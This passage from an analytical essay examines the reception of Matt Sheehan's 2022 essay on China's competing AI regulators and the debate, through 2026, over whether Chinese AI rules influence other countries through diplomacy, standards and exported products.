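CAICT stands to benefit from the ethics review measures. It and another standards institute plan to write supporting standards on risk assessment, ethics committees, service centres and the skills reviewers need, and CAICT has said it will explore opening its own service centre. This would raise a stronger worry about rent seeking than certification does, because a company can do without a certificate, but a company without an adequate ethics committee needs someone to review its sensitive projects. The measures stop a centre from doing both the initial review and the expert check on the same project, but do not stop an organisation that helped write the standards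 from running a centre.

In May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot programme for the system in provinces that already have national pilot zones for AI in industry, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports.

Industrial policy is also giving MIIT a larger role. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), translated by CSET, lists MIIT as the first issuer, ahead of the CAC. This fits Sheehan's expectation that the ministry would gain influence as attention moved beyond the internet, although leading an initiative for manufacturers is different from taking over regulation from the CAC.

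The case for an MIIT takeover is weaker for vehicles and medical AI, the essay's two examples. In 2023 Sheehan noted that local governments had written rules for autonomous vehicles. In medicine, other authorities could have a role because Article 35 of the new ethics measures gives precedence to a department's own review rules for its sector, as long as they agree with the spirit of the measures.

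## Reception and the argument over whether Chinese rules matter abroad

Sheehan wrote for readers outside China, but the essay seems to have drawn only a small response from them. The wider argument has grown a great deal since 2022. American politicians now cite China when arguing for and against regulating AI, and Chinese diplomats promote their own ideas about how the world should govern it. So far, few countries, if any, appear to have copied a Chinese AI regulation.

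### What readers made of the essay

Within days, the biometrics industry news site Biometric Update published a response, *Chinese regulators vying to be the hub of control over AI*. The article summarised the three approaches, likening CAICT to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and calling MOST's position "almost American". It also objected that Sheehan "soft-pedals" the Communist Party's power to influence the industry, a power the Party had already used. It expected Xi Jinping to influence the outcome behind the scenes, and doubted that democracies would find clear analogies in China's experience.

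The objection describes the essay fairly. Sheehan mentions the "party-state" once but never names the Communist Party, and he doesn't say that the CAC is a Party body. He corrects this in his 2023 paper, where he writes that the overriding goal of the rules is to serve the Party's agenda, especially control of information.

Sheehan, however, disagrees about Xi's personal role. Xi decided to cancel the share offering of the financial company Ant Group and tied himself to the "zero COVID" policy, but Sheehan found no sign of similar involvement in AI. State media did not describe Xi as directing the AI regulations, which are also not as uncompromising as policies he has taken over. This inference relies on a lack of evidence, but it is reasonable. It also concerns only Xi, and the Party's Central Committee had called for action on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in December 2020.

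The Digital Watch Observatory, which tracks digital policy, posted a short, undated summary titled *China's attempts to regulate AI* that links to the essay. The summary repeats Sheehan's three-part scheme but calls CAICT's initiative weak on implementation, whereas Sheehan was impressed by how quickly CAICT put principles into practice.

Later writers seem to have used Sheehan's longer papers more than the essay. The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, a think tank, reprinted his 2023 paper, and Carnegie still promotes it alongside his newer commentary. Scholars may have cited the essay more often than these two examples suggest. But the 2023 paper covers much of the same material in more detail and repeats, almost word for word, the essay's central sentence on who needs to study the rules. After July 2023 there was little reason to cite the essay, except for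 its comparison of the three agencies.

### Rules for companies, made by a state that ignores them

In 2023 Sheehan answered the objection that the Party can disregard its own rules. He granted that there is some truth in this, but argued that people who focus on it overlook the regulations, which change what companies build even if the Party does not consider itself bound by them.

Sheehan's best evidence comes from food delivery. In July 2022, an engineering manager at one of the two dominant platforms told him that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority. Meituan, one of the two, stated in its public registry filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. One manager's word and a company's description of itself don't prove much about couriers' lives, and Sheehan adds that couriers' work still appears gruelling. But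 they suggest that engineers were working on a problem the sceptics would expect them to ignore.

Generative AI offers a second example of Chinese rules changing what companies do. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, some companies waited several months for regulators to approve their models, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

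The sceptics do have a narrower point, which is that a foreign reader can't tell from the text of some Chinese rules alone what a company will have to do. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) observed in *Lessons From the World’s Two Experiments in AI Governance* that some requirements are so vague that they mainly shift power from companies to regulators, who can then force whatever changes they want. This is a good reason to study enforcement as well as wording.

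Another objection is that the rules work, but their purpose is censorship and they don't limit state surveillance. Sheehan largely agrees with these facts. He acknowledged the surveillance at the start of the essay, and in 2024 he wrote that the regulations give citizens "meaningful protection" from companies but not from the party-state. He noted that many foreigners see this as a contradiction that defeats a core purpose of regulating technology.

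The Chinese authorities suppressed labour organising among couriers while also restricting the algorithms that platforms used to manage them. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes. In January 2021 a driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. That summer, they told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times.

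While the CAC was consulting on its own rules, one expert brought up New York City's directory of algorithms. That directory covers algorithms used by city agencies and helps citizens monitor their government, whereas China's registry covers companies' algorithms and mainly informs the state.

Sheehan replies that tools such as disclosure requirements and model audits can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight in another. This is convincing for the tools, since a regulator can use a registry to collect information about racial bias as easily as about blocked keywords, but less so for the power behind them, such as the CAC's ability to hold up a chatbot's filing. A democratic regulator could copy the filing requirement, but its courts would probably not let it act as freely.

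### How Americans have used the Chinese example

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's comparison of Europe and China is close to the kind of study the essay asked for. The EU's AI Act, still a draft in February 2023, was a "horizontal" law that covered nearly all uses of AI. It sorted them into four levels of risk and left the precise requirements largely to technical standards. China took a "vertical" approach with separate regulations, though they shared a registry.

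They concluded that neither approach is sufficient on its own. One general law can't set meaningful requirements for every use of AI, and a collection of separate rules becomes confusing and expensive to follow. The better starting point depends on a country's institutions. A horizontal law needs a legislature that can amend it as the technology changes, while vertical rules need agencies that coordinate and have enough technical staff.

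A government could use this advice without sharing any of the Party's aims. But Sheehan's essay had expected Europe to learn a different lesson. He thought China's experience could inform the debate over a right to explanation, and the comparison does not discuss whether Chinese companies had managed to explain their algorithms.

Two months later, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, used Chinese regulation much more crudely. In the week that the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI, he called it "a wake-up call to the nation" and said the United States must not let China "write the rules of the road", according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort to Get Ahead of Artificial Intelligence*. His proposal would have required companies to let independent experts test AI systems before release and to give users access to the findings, but he had not yet drafted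 a bill, Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

Sheehan cited Schumer's warning as an example of using Chinese regulation to score political points, which he considered as much a mistake as dismissing it. Three months later the CAC softened the draft that had alarmed Schumer, which supports Sheehan's view. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) took the softening as a sign of balance and suggested that American regulators could learn from China's approach.

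By 2026, competition with China was being used to argue the opposite. In May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours beforehand, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, with voluntary government testing of powerful models thirty days before release instead of ninety.

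Sheehan answered that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. He did not credit the regulations, because he thought capital, researchers and computing power mattered far more. But he thought China had limited the damage by issuing narrow rules, revising them quickly and leaving details to technical standards.

China's record shows that a country can regulate heavily and still advance quickly, but nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have got without the rules. Sheehan also acknowledges that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year.

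In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (September 2026), Carr saw "a China-shaped hole" in the American debate. Her main example was a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, moves on to regulation and coordination among democracies, and ends with global agreements that include China. Carr objected that the plan treats China as the difficult last participant in a system others must build first, when China already has filing, assessment, technical standards and government oversight. But she did not want other countries to copy China's rules.

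Carr is right that these institutions exist, but they are less like Amodei's plan than she suggests. She concedes that China's procedures are "not identical" to embedded evaluators, but thinks they serve some of the same functions. The CAC's pre-release tests mostly cover content, and the framework that covers loss of human control is only guidance. Carr quotes a Carnegie paper that describes the framework as a way to improve safety "without the need for heavy handed regulatory interventions". This rather weakens her case that China already has the rules Silicon Valley is asking for.

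In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) described the same system as a commercial threat. They argued that if other countries adopt Beijing's standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, and American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. A company would face such a dilemma if, for example, it had to pass a test abroad like the CAICT safety benchmark on how models handle "sensitive politics", which includes territorial sovereignty and historical issues.

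Wong and Fedasiuk described a danger but wrote that the outcome was "not yet predetermined". They allowed that China's engagement may have been more performative than substantive, but still expected it to win Beijing goodwill. They advised Washington to take part in international talks on AI governance. Like Carr, they took for granted that Chinese rules deserve attention, a point Sheehan had felt he needed to argue in 2022.

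### Diplomacy, adoption and standards

The essay ended by suggesting that success at home could give China regulatory influence abroad. A year and a half later, Sheehan wrote that being a model for others was a "nice-to-have" for Beijing and not a significant reason for the regulations. A government seeking world leadership in AI governance would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, a minor topic in the international debate, or with "deep synthesis", a term that foreigners didn't use. Chinese policy advisers had even hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act first, and found it harder to go ahead without it.

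That argument is persuasive for the rules of 2021 to 2023, but Chinese foreign policy has since become more ambitious. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance and proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi gave a keynote speech on the subject in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Three days later, *Who should regulate global AI?* (Ruwitch, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, said China had just made a big play for global leadership. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in an Australian think tank's outlet, The Strategist, called these efforts largely self-serving.

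Other governments can welcome this diplomacy without changing their laws. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) found that developing countries use Chinese AI products selectively and attend Chinese training seminars, but had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push or backed its proposed institutions. China's legislature voted on the agreement for the new organisation after Basu wrote, so some governments may have moved closer to supporting it since, though joining it would still be different from adopting Chinese rules.

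Basu does not name any country that has copied a Chinese AI regulation. Many governments now block websites or shut down the internet, but Basu attributes this mainly to their domestic politics.

Vietnam is a good test of whether Chinese rules matter abroad, because it borders China and also has a ruling Communist Party. Yet its AI law follows the EU's AI Act. Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model* reports that the draft copied key elements of the Act and had four levels of risk, from banned uses to low-risk ones under voluntary standards. EqualOcean, a business outlet that focuses on China, also says the law "clearly draws on" the European one, and warns Chinese companies that they will have to adapt to Vietnam's rules.

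Vietnamese copyright law offers the closest thing to a parallel with China. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Clarifies AI Authorship Training Data and Copyright Liability* compares a Vietnamese decree with Chinese court decisions. Both require enough human judgement and control over the output, and Chinese courts have generally declined to treat AI as an author. But the law firm describes only a similarity and does not claim that Vietnam borrowed the idea. The Chinese decisions are also case law, which has little to do with the three approaches in Sheehan's essay.

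One country's choice can't settle whether Chinese rules matter abroad, and borrowing in minor regulations would be easy to miss. Borrowing in the other direction is plausible, however. Sheehan thinks New York's directory may have helped inspire China's registry.

Chinese rules could also spread through exported products, without any change in foreign law. Sheehan predicted in 2023 that the rules would become the default settings of Chinese exports, affecting language models in Indonesia and self-driving cars in Europe. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use it. But neither writer measures how often this happens, and developers abroad can modify the Chinese models whose weights are public.

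Technical standards may be the more important route. On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country was leading work on 29 basic international AI standards, in areas such as data governance and safety, and on 49 more for industries such as manufacturing. The regulator said China was also leading the first proposed international standard on governing generative AI, according to People's Daily Online's *世界初の生成AIガバナンス推進の国際標準 中国が先頭に立ち提案* (2026). If another country's law required companies to follow one of these standards, China would have influenced that law without anyone copying a Chinese regulation.

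The figures come from a Chinese official and were reported by state media, which did not compare them with other countries' totals or say how many of the 78 standards were finished. Leading the work on a standard also doesn't guarantee that the final text will reflect Chinese regulation, because experts from other countries help draft international standards and can change the text.
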